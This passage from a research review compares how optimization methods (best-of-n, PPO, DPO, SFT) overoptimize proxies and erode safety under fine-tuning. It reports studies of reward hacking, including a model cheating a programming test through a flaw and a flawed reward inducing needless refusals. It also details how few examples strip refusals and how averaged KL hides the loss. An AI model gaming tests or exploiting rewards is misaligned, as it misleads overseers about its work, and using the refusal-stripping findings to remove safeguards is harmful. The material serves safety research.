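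Marks also doubted that the example was closely related to the overoptimization seen in experiments. Best-of-n overoptimizes in practice, but in the toy model stronger filtering always increases truth. RL doesn't fit well either, because truth in the toy model falls from the first step, whereas true reward in experiments usually rises before it declines. The toy model does show why filtering can be impractical. If the mean of c were 4 instead of 2, only about one answer in 2.7 million would be as persuasive as the RL model's average answer.

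LawrenceC described a case in which even perfectly trained RL does worse than filtering. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the original distribution and returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. At the same KL divergence, perfectly trained RL, which maximizes average reward, returns it 38% of the time. This failure occurs only when the score contains a huge error, and developers can prevent it by capping extreme rewards.

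The argument also applies to choosing among whole models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that if developers with an imperfect test for misalignment keep training new models until one passes, that model is as likely to be aligned as any other that passes. If they train on the test instead, passing may no longer be evidence of alignment. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training on the test might also make more of the models aligned. If 20% of models are aligned, and 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones pass, then 43% of the models that pass are aligned. Training on the test until every model passes would give a better result than this if it raised the aligned share to 50%, but a worse one if the share stayed at 20%. Selection is therefore not always safer, because the comparison also depends on how much training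 on the test raises the aligned share.

### Why on-policy training might be gentler

The claim that RL is gentler compares it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on a fixed set of answers. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes RL as local improvement, since rewards change behavior only in situations that the current model gets into. If the model never starts an answer in the style of some dataset, RL does not directly teach it that style, but SFT on that dataset does, however unlikely the model was to write that way.

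Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give this idea a mathematical form. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and that a share w of the reference model's answers are correct. Discarding the incorrect ones leaves a distribution ln(1/w) nats from the reference model. For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q ‖ reference) = ln(1/w) + KL(q ‖ the reference model's correct answers)

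The last term cannot be negative, so no policy that always succeeds is closer to the reference model than the reference model restricted to its own correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient RL converges to the closest always-successful policy that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes that the representable policies form a convex set, which may not be true of real networks.

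For example, suppose a model solves a problem with a short correct answer 16% of the time and a long correct answer 4% of the time. Ideal RL makes it give the short answer 80% of the time and the long one 20%, which moves it 1.6 nats from the original model. Perfect imitation of a dataset that contains only the long answer moves it 3.2 nats. If the dataset instead contains only a correct answer that the model gives once in a million attempts, the distance is 13.8 nats, though all three trained policies are always correct.

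The source of the training answers seems to matter more here than the RL algorithm. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO reached a given accuracy with much less KL divergence than SFT on outside answers. A variant that reinforced only the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, behaved like GRPO, while a direct preference method with fixed pairs behaved like SFT. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for training that shortens mathematical reasoning. SFT on freshly sampled answers shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset shortened it less and substantially reduced accuracy. Neither experiment measured safety, but the results suggest that expert iteration should change a model about as little as RL does if developers refresh its samples often enough.

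In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a case where training on a model's own samples loses its advantage over training on given examples. They simulated old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves, and measured how much of the old curve a model stopped covering as it learned the new one. A model with a single bell curve lost slightly more when trained on its own samples than on given examples, 0.70 against 0.64. A model with two bell curves, one of which already covered the old knowledge, lost almost nothing when trained on its own samples and 0.12 when trained on given examples. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the model with two curves, since they already produce many kinds of answer.

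On-policy sampling also doesn't set an absolute limit, because training can reinforce any answer it samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with their starting models, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. One RL-trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, but failed to solve 175 that its starting model did. RL can still turn an occasional behavior into a routine one. In an earlier version of that model, it raised single-attempt accuracy on hard graph-coloring problems from 12% to 96%.

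How much this restraint helps safety depends on how the model behaves before RL. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses the term "safety buffer" for the protection a model gets when safety training makes harmful answers too rare for RL to sample and reinforce. OpenAI researchers similarly hypothesize in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model's initial behavior matters more in RL than in SFT.

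A small move from the original model can also be harmful. Suppose a model passes a programming test with a genuine solution 1% of the time and by exploiting a flaw in the test 4% of the time. The closest policy that always passes is 3.0 nats away, and it cheats in 80% of its answers. Training the model to imitate its genuine solutions perfectly would move it 4.6 nats and remove the cheating. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related problem in RL on checkable tasks. When correct solutions are improbable under the base model, training tends to reinforce the answers the model was already most likely to give, even if they are wrong.

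### What the claims predict

The claim that on-policy training does less damage has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which Shenfeld and colleagues defend for forgetting, on-policy methods do less damage only because they change the model less. This is compatible with the view that safety failures follow the amount of optimization, since the algorithm matters only through its effect on KL divergence. In the strong form, on-policy training would be safer even at the same KL divergence, because it moves probability toward answers the model already gave.

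| Claim | Methods compared | At equal proxy reward | At equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount alone matters | Any that use the same score | More damage from whichever moved further | Equal damage |
| RL breaks useful correlations | RL and best-of-n | Lower true reward from RL | Lower true reward from RL |
| On-policy training is gentler, weak form | On-policy methods and fixed data | Less KL divergence and less damage from on-policy methods | Equal damage |
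| On-policy training is gentler, strong form | On-policy methods and fixed data | Less damage from on-policy methods | Less damage from on-policy methods |

SFT maximizes no proxy reward, so comparisons that include it usually match methods by accuracy on the new task instead. Comparisons at equal KL divergence can mislead when one method gains less proxy reward per nat. If RL gains less proxy reward than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, it could look as safe even if it loses more true reward for each point of proxy reward it gains.

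## The case that what is trained matters more than amount or algorithm

A third view is that safety failures depend mainly on which behaviors training changes, rather than on the amount of optimization or the algorithm. A model's safety may rest on a small part of its behavior, such as the opening words of its answers to harmful requests. Training that shifts those words can make the model unsafe even if it changes the model very little overall, whatever the algorithm, while training that alters its tone can change it much more without harm. Gao and colleagues' warning about small, well-aimed changes fits this view.

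### What a KL budget allows

Sort the possible answers to a prompt into those that show some bad behavior and those that don't. Let p be the probability that the reference model shows the behavior, and q the probability that the policy does. Sorting discards the differences between individual answers, which cannot increase KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(policy ‖ reference)

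If p is 0.001 and the policy has moved 1 nat on this prompt, q can be as high as 0.22. At that value, the left side is 1.19 − 0.19 = 1.00. The table gives the limit for other distances and for a behavior that starts out much rarer.

| KL divergence on the prompt (nats) | Highest rate, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Highest rate, starting from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
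| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 18% |

The policy that reaches 22% makes every bad answer about 221 times as likely and every other answer 0.78 times as likely. It is the target policy for a score that rewards only the bad behavior. Removing the behavior completely takes only 0.001 nats, so training could do this and use almost all of the 1 nat to change the model's tone. One policy 1 nat from the reference model can therefore show the behavior in 22% of its answers while another at the same distance never shows it. However, an ideal optimizer would reach these two policies only from different scores, and the amount view is about methods that share a score.

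### How averages hide a change

The limit is much weaker when researchers average KL divergence over many prompts, because a large change on a few prompts barely raises the average. If a model refused a certain kind of harmful request 99% of the time and now always complies, its KL divergence from the original model is 4.6 nats on those prompts. If they are one prompt in a hundred and nothing else changes, the average is 0.046 nats, about 7% of the KL divergence from choosing the best of four answers. An average budget of 1 nat would allow the model to comply with every such request even if they made up a fifth of all prompts.

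Averaging over tokens makes the measured change even smaller. If the first token decides whether the model complies, and its answers are 300 tokens long, 4.6 nats for the whole answer is 0.015 nats per token. Averaged over all the prompts, the change is 0.00015 nats per token.

### Small and harmless training sets

This arithmetic shows only what could happen, but experiments have found large losses of safety after very little training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Training on ten harmful examples raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received a GPT-4 judge's highest harmfulness rating from 2% to 89%. Ordinary instruction data had a smaller effect. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday requests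 and answers, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. More passes did not reliably raise the share further, perhaps because overfitting made the models worse at answering anything.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger losses after full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. They started with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some of which they had first trained to refuse every harmful request in their benchmark. After the fine-tuning, one of these Llama models complied with 85.7% of the requests, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66% to 52%. With 5,000 examples instead of 100, the MMLU score fell to 31%, but compliance was lower, at 74.8%. The extra training did not make the model more compliant, though a model that damaged may also be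 less able to give a harmful answer.

The choice of examples affected how much safety the model lost. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful data, compliance reached 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. The model therefore lost safety even when the harmless data was carefully chosen. This counts against the simplest version of the third view, that bad behavior comes from bad examples. The view is more plausible as a claim about which behaviors the training affects, since harmless examples can disturb refusals too.

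After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero, which suggests that the model could still recognize these requests and had only stopped refusing them. Guo and colleagues also copied the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the first token of the answer, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence because almost no computation remains after the final layer.

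The method of updating the weights also mattered. With LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves, the same Llama model complied with 24.5% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000. LoRA may have changed the model less, in which case the amount of optimization could explain both numbers.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tried to separate the effect of the data's content from that of the training procedure. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on two instruction datasets, then repeated the training with the same questions but the model's own answers. Training on its own answers reduced safety far less, and they concluded that the content or format of the data was the main cause. But training a model on a fair sample of its own answers does not, on average,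 push it in any direction at first, so these runs probably also changed the model less. Chance also affected the results, since changing only the random seed produced models that fulfilled 73% or 82% of unsafe requests.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

This fragility may arise because safety training changes little beyond the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They found that 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In ordinary text, people who apologize and decline rarely go on to help, so the base model could already complete a refusal,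 and safety training only had to teach it to start one.

To find out where safety training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues obtained a harmful answer to each instruction from a model that would not refuse. They gave each answer to the base model and the safety-trained model, and at every token position they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. These values measure how differently the two models would continue from each point in a harmful answer. They do not add up to the KL divergence of whole answers, which depends on what the safety-trained model itself writes, and it almost never writes these harmful answers. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, where it was small. When given the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model often completed it.

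A made-up example shows why changing only the opening of an answer is enough to bring back harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening times the probability of harmful content after that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 50% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of harmful content after it at 80%. Harmful answers then fall from 40% to 0.08%. If later training raises the probability of a compliant opening back to 50%, harmful answers return to 40%, although nothing after the opening has changed. The KL divergence of the resulting model from the safety-trained model is 2.8 nats.

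Fine-tuning on harmful examples followed this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. Harmless data had a similar but smaller effect. Ten updates on a dialogue-summarizing dataset raised the rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in style causes this effect. The safety-trained model often opens with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while responses in the dataset start with the answer itself. Training the model to drop these phrases requires large changes to its predictions for the first tokens, which may also disrupt the openings of refusals.

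*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation. It assumes that harmless training at first avoids the few directions in weight space on which safety depends. It proves that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the training loss then bends the model's path toward those directions. Safety loss grows with at least the fourth power of training time in the early phase, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by at least 16. The summarizing experiment fits this explanation poorly, because the updates that affect the openings of answers were large from the start.

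Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by modifying the fine-tuning loss to limit how much the model's predictions could change at each token position. In separate runs, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples and on school mathematics.

| Limit on movement | Harmful answers after harmful training | Mathematics accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
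| Weak, all tokens | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Medium, all tokens | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strong, all tokens | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Tight on the first five tokens, weak afterward | 4.6% | 37.4% |

Protecting five tokens preserved most of the model's safety and most of what it could learn. This is good evidence that where a model changes matters, although a medium limit on every token did nearly as well. The protection worked less well when *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applied it to a smaller Llama model trained on harmful data. There, 36% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 5% under ordinary fine-tuning.

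The training schedule can matter as much as the data. On the summarizing dataset, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the summaries were just as good. The same change made no difference when the training examples were harmful.

### Why later tokens change so little

Several training methods can produce shallow refusals. In SFT, people write refusals that start at the beginning of an answer, so the model is never trained to stop partway through a harmful one. Qi and colleagues argue that in RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would write after one.

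In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason that applies to both SFT and DPO. A network assigns each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. SFT pushes up the logit of the correct token, and the strength of the push equals one minus that token's probability. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. Once the refusal is under way and the next token has a probability of 95%, the push is only 0.05.

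Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every token after some point, SFT and DPO with small enough steps leave its behavior beyond that point almost unchanged. They also measured token probabilities in two Llama base models. The average rose steeply over the first few tokens but leveled off at around 0.5, where SFT's training signal is still half its maximum strength. The theorem explains why training concentrates on the first few tokens, but it doesn't predict a sharp cutoff in real models.

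Developers can make refusals extend deeper into an answer without changing the algorithm. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model was further from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers, but it was also safer after more fine-tuning. When it was then trained on the summarizing dataset, it gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% without the artificial examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting DPO's training data in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including deep into the answer.

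The wording of refusals may matter too. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn stock refusals quickly and lose them easily because these phrases have little connection to the request. They instead trained models to explain why each request was harmful. After further training on harmless data, these models gave harmful answers 59% to 70% of the time, compared with 75% to 87% for models trained on stock refusals. But much of that advantage was present before the further training. The model trained to explain lost clearly less safety in only one of three comparisons, where its rate of harmful answers rose by 26 percentage points, compared with 38 for the model trained on stock refusals.

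Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for tokens that safety depends on. They compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its base model on safe answers to harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising the logits of the 50 tokens cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect. This is unsurprising, because a model pushed to write "I" and "cannot" will usually refuse. Banning the 50 tokens better tests whether safety depends on them, and it raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model evidently had other ways to avoid harmful answers.

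Wang and colleagues also found that applying the same KL penalty to all tokens worked badly during harmful fine-tuning. A weak penalty failed to preserve refusals, and a strong one stopped the model from learning its new task. Applying a penalty only to the safety tokens worked better.

### The reply from the amount view

Defenders of the amount view can accept these results and still say that a KL budget limits the worst case. If a policy has moved only 0.01 nats on a prompt, a behavior that started at a rate of 0.1% cannot exceed 0.8%, whatever the data or algorithm. A general limit in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* implies that the average rate of harm can rise by no more than the square root of twice the average KL divergence, plus an error term for the safety filter used in training. This limit is loose, since it allows a rise of 14 percentage points at 0.01 nats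 and any rise at half a nat.

The limit also applies only to average harm over the prompts on which researchers measure KL divergence. In the example with one harmful prompt in a hundred, average harm rises by one percentage point even though the model now complies with every harmful request. Researchers can address this by measuring KL divergence on harmful prompts, where the same change is 4.6 nats. Springer and colleagues show that if the original model already answers exactly as its designers want, the average fall in the log-probability of those ideal answers equals the forward KL divergence on the prompts that matter for safety. Those prompts may be very different from the ones in the fine-tuning data.

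Some measurements support this reply. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless examples chosen because they posed little risk to safety had moved very little on harmful prompts. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) describes a method that preserved safety better than competing methods and moved the model less over the first four tokens of answers to harmful prompts, though by a similar amount over the next four. Researchers can therefore use KL divergence to detect a loss of safety when they know which prompts and tokens to examine.

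Researchers may not know in advance which prompts to measure. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer leads to bad behavior on many unrelated prompts. Even on the right prompts, KL divergence does not distinguish harm from rewording. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with "I cannot help" 98% of the time, refuses in other words 1% of the time and complies 1% of the time. Training it to always refuse in the other words gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the original model, and so does training it to always comply. To tell these changes apart, researchers have to look at what the model now writes or at the direction of the change inside the network, for example along the activation patterns associated with refusal.

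## Answer quality at equal KL divergence

If only the amount of optimization mattered, models trained with two different methods would give equally good answers when both methods optimized the same score and moved the models equally far from their reference model. Several teams have tested this by plotting quality against KL divergence for different methods. They measured quality by a gold reward model's scores, a judge's preferences between answers, or how positive a movie review sounded. None reported how often a model gave harmful answers, so their results can show that methods differ in quality at equal KL divergence, but not which method is safer.

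### Best-of-n and PPO on the same proxy

Gao and colleagues ran the original experiment at OpenAI in 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then took a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human demonstrations, and optimized it against each proxy. Some runs used best-of-n, and others used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

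Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell. Two different curves fitted the results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold reward gained = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold reward gained = d × (α − β × ln d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement, but each method has its own values. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality began to fall later. For PPO, a single value of α fit every proxy size.

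Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula is less well supported because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which cannot be right. However, the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

The formulas imply that best-of-n loses its whole gain in quality at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times. If both methods peaked at 4 nats, best-of-n would return to the reference model's quality at 16 nats and PPO at about 30. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples per prompt to reach 16 nats, while PPO would only need more training.

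Answer quality peaked at different KL divergences for the two methods, because PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve or worsen answers by the same amount. Best-of-n therefore gave better answers at a small KL divergence, but at a large one its answers could already be getting worse while PPO's were still improving. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

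This contradicts the simplest version of the amount view, in which KL divergence measures the amount of optimization and equal amounts do equal damage. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" across algorithms. KL divergence may just be a poor measure of how strongly each method optimized the proxy, so they did not conclude that the algorithm itself matters.

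### Equal proxy reward instead of equal KL divergence

Best-of-n and PPO both maximize proxy reward, so it is the obvious alternative to KL divergence as a measure of optimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike than they did when plotted against KL divergence. PPO still needed more proxy reward than best-of-n at first to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

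Davidad argued that RL breaks the link between a high rating and a good answer, while filtering preserves it. If so, PPO should have less gold reward than best-of-n at any given proxy reward. The early part of the curves fits that prediction, but PPO's higher peak does not. The test is limited because gold reward measures general quality, not truth, and the experiments mostly used default PPO settings.

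Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised PPO's proxy reward but did not measurably change its gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings. KL divergence was therefore a better guide to gold reward than proxy reward when they compared PPO runs with different penalties, although proxy reward was the better guide when they compared PPO with best-of-n.

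### Why gold reward falls

Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, an answer's expected gold reward rises linearly with its proxy reward, as truth did with persuasiveness under filtering in Sam Marks's toy model. Part of any gain in proxy reward is only noise, so heavy optimization is wasteful, but it never makes the answers worse.

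Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They interpret β as mostly measuring this failure, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies get larger.

The failure can occur without training the policy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) took 60,000 answers to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. True reward under best-of-n rose and then collapsed as n increased. With only the top 5% of answers misjudged, random selection weighted toward high scores beat best-of-n by about 10% from around n = 50.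 At that n, there is about a 92% chance that at least one sample is misjudged, in which case best-of-n always returns a misjudged answer.

They also proved that, as n grows, the true reward of best-of-n can change direction at most once. It can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, so the theorem does not show that reward hacking is inevitable, although they present it that way. In their experiments with trained proxies, some proxies were so poor that any selection made the answers worse.

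### The ideal policy and the trained one

PPO's inefficiency is puzzling because, in theory, best-of-n and KL-penalized RL lead to similar policies. The similarity may fail when the proxy is wrong. Or it may hold for the ideal policy, which PPO reaches indirectly or not at all.

Khalaf and colleagues developed a method, Best-of-Poisson, that helps to separate these explanations. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many samples, and returns the highest-scoring one. If the reward is an answer's quantile among the reference model's answers, this method almost exactly matches the ideal policy for KL-penalized RL without any training. At equal proxy reward, the two policies' KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007 nats. In the experiments, true reward under Best-of-Poisson rose and fell much as it did under best-of-n.

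A simplified version of their setup shows how close the ideal policies are. Suppose an answer's true reward equals its quantile, from 0 to 1, except that answers in the proxy's top 5% are worthless. The table compares best-of-n with the ideal policy for RL on the quantile, at the same KL divergence.

| KL divergence (nats) | n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, ideal RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
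| 0.64 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1.84 | 16 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 2.93 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The two policies improve and fail at about the same KL divergences. If real PPO had behaved like ideal RL on a well-scaled reward, Gao and colleagues would have seen two similar curves. The gap they found probably came from how PPO changes a network during training, although differences between their proxies' raw scores and quantiles may also have contributed.

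### A ceiling on what any method can gain

Aouad and colleagues approached the question from the other side in September 2026. They asked how much gold reward any policy could gain, whatever the algorithm, with a KL budget K and a proxy based on M comparisons. Their theoretical model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality for KL divergence then gives, for every positive number t,

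gain ≤ K/t + t × σ²/2

The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the two terms equal:

gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

To double that ceiling, developers would have to quadruple the KL divergence.

The amount of data sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of those 2M for the user's prompt. If a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M.

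With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, data becomes the limiting factor at 7.6 nats. Moving the model past that point cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data would raise the threshold by only 2.3 nats. Developers rarely know p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, so the formula is more useful for showing how the safe distance grows with data than for setting a KL budget.

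To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. They repeated the analysis with policy tilting, which reweights the same answers by the ideal RL formula. The square root of ln M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with both methods. Plain ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

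These results support the amount view only for idealized optimization. A good fit for both methods shows that their peaks follow the same trend as data increases, but not that the peaks are equally high. The experiments varied M and did not test the whole joint law. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, so they did not test whether PPO or DPO comes close to the ceiling. The ceiling levels off once the data limit applies, so it cannot predict how far a real model's quality will fall beyond that point.

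### Direct preference methods have the same hump

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that direct preference methods can overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method that stops training on a pair once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. They ran each method with seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

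For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the constraint on KL divergence was weak, models typically did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. This decline started before the models had seen any example twice, so it cannot be explained by repeated exposure to the same examples, the usual cause of overfitting. The win rate also rose and then fell when training penalized length, so the models were not just exploiting a preference for long summaries.

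The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the data don't show that direct methods behave more like PPO than like best-of-n.

The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point under the same settings and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO barely overoptimized. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results probably differ because in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is a better proxy. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed when they changed the policy's size, and their larger proxies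 did reduce overoptimization.

Direct methods are also hard to compare with others by proxy reward. The closest equivalent is how accurately the policy ranks the preference pairs, but for DPO and SLiC this accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. Training loss was no better at predicting it.

### DPO, PPO and the source of the answers

The first comparison of DPO and PPO at equal KL divergence favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, they recorded reward and KL divergence every 100 training steps. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence.

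DPO even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no flawed proxy to exploit, so overoptimization cannot explain why it did worse. PPO gained less reward at the same KL divergence, as it had in its comparison with best-of-n. The experiment is good evidence that algorithms with the same ideal policy can perform differently in practice, but it provides little evidence about which of them does more damage when the score is wrong.

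In the same paper, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, but Rafailov and colleagues did not match the two models on KL divergence.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares online training, in which the model samples new answers throughout, with offline training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Both used the IPO loss, so only the source of the answers differed. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and relabeled four public datasets. Online training used a smaller preference model trained on those labels, while offline training used the labels directly. The policies had 770 million parameters.

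Quality rose and then fell with KL divergence under both online and offline training. At equal KL divergence, online training generally gave better answers, and its peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for general chat and harmlessness. Tuning does not explain the advantage, since Tang and colleagues used one group of settings for the online runs but combined the results of many settings for the offline ones.

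Of these comparisons, the results on the harmlessness dataset come closest to measuring safety, but they show only how often the large preference model preferred a policy's answers to those of a fixed strong policy. A model could raise that win rate by wording its refusals better, without refusing more harmful requests.

Online training also exposes a model to a wider range of answers, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every answer and label from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. Using the data in its original order would have reproduced the online run, so only the order differed. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled data was barely better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, general chat, it nearly matched online training. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers have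 to come from a model close to the current one, but not necessarily the current one itself.

Offline training improved only slightly on the starting model even when both answers in each pair came from a highly successful online policy. The gap between online and offline training also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that did not contrast preferred and rejected answers. Offline training did improve when the answers came from a model close to the starting model.

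The results for DPO and online IPO are compatible because the experiments changed different things. DPO and PPO differ both in their losses and in where their answers come from, so PPO may have lost because of how it learns, despite an advantage from fresh answers. Tang and colleagues avoided PPO partly because it has no natural offline version. Their experiment better isolates the effect of where the answers come from, and it supports the strong claim for on-policy training, at least for answer quality, because fresh answers gave better results at the same KL divergence. Beyond the peak, however, further online training still made the answers worse.

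### Differences among policy-gradient algorithms

Policy-gradient algorithms also differ from one another. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, on Qwen models that answer questions about images. GRPO scales each answer's reward by how widely rewards vary among answers to the same prompt. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to that prompt. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with different limits on how far each update can change the model.

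The deliberately flawed reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for anything similar, and −1 for all other answers, whether or not the question was harmful. A larger Qwen model judged how often the trained models exploited the reward, mostly by refusing questions they should have answered.

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at every size | 48–53% at every size |
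| RLOO | 67–68% at every size | 67–68% at every size |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

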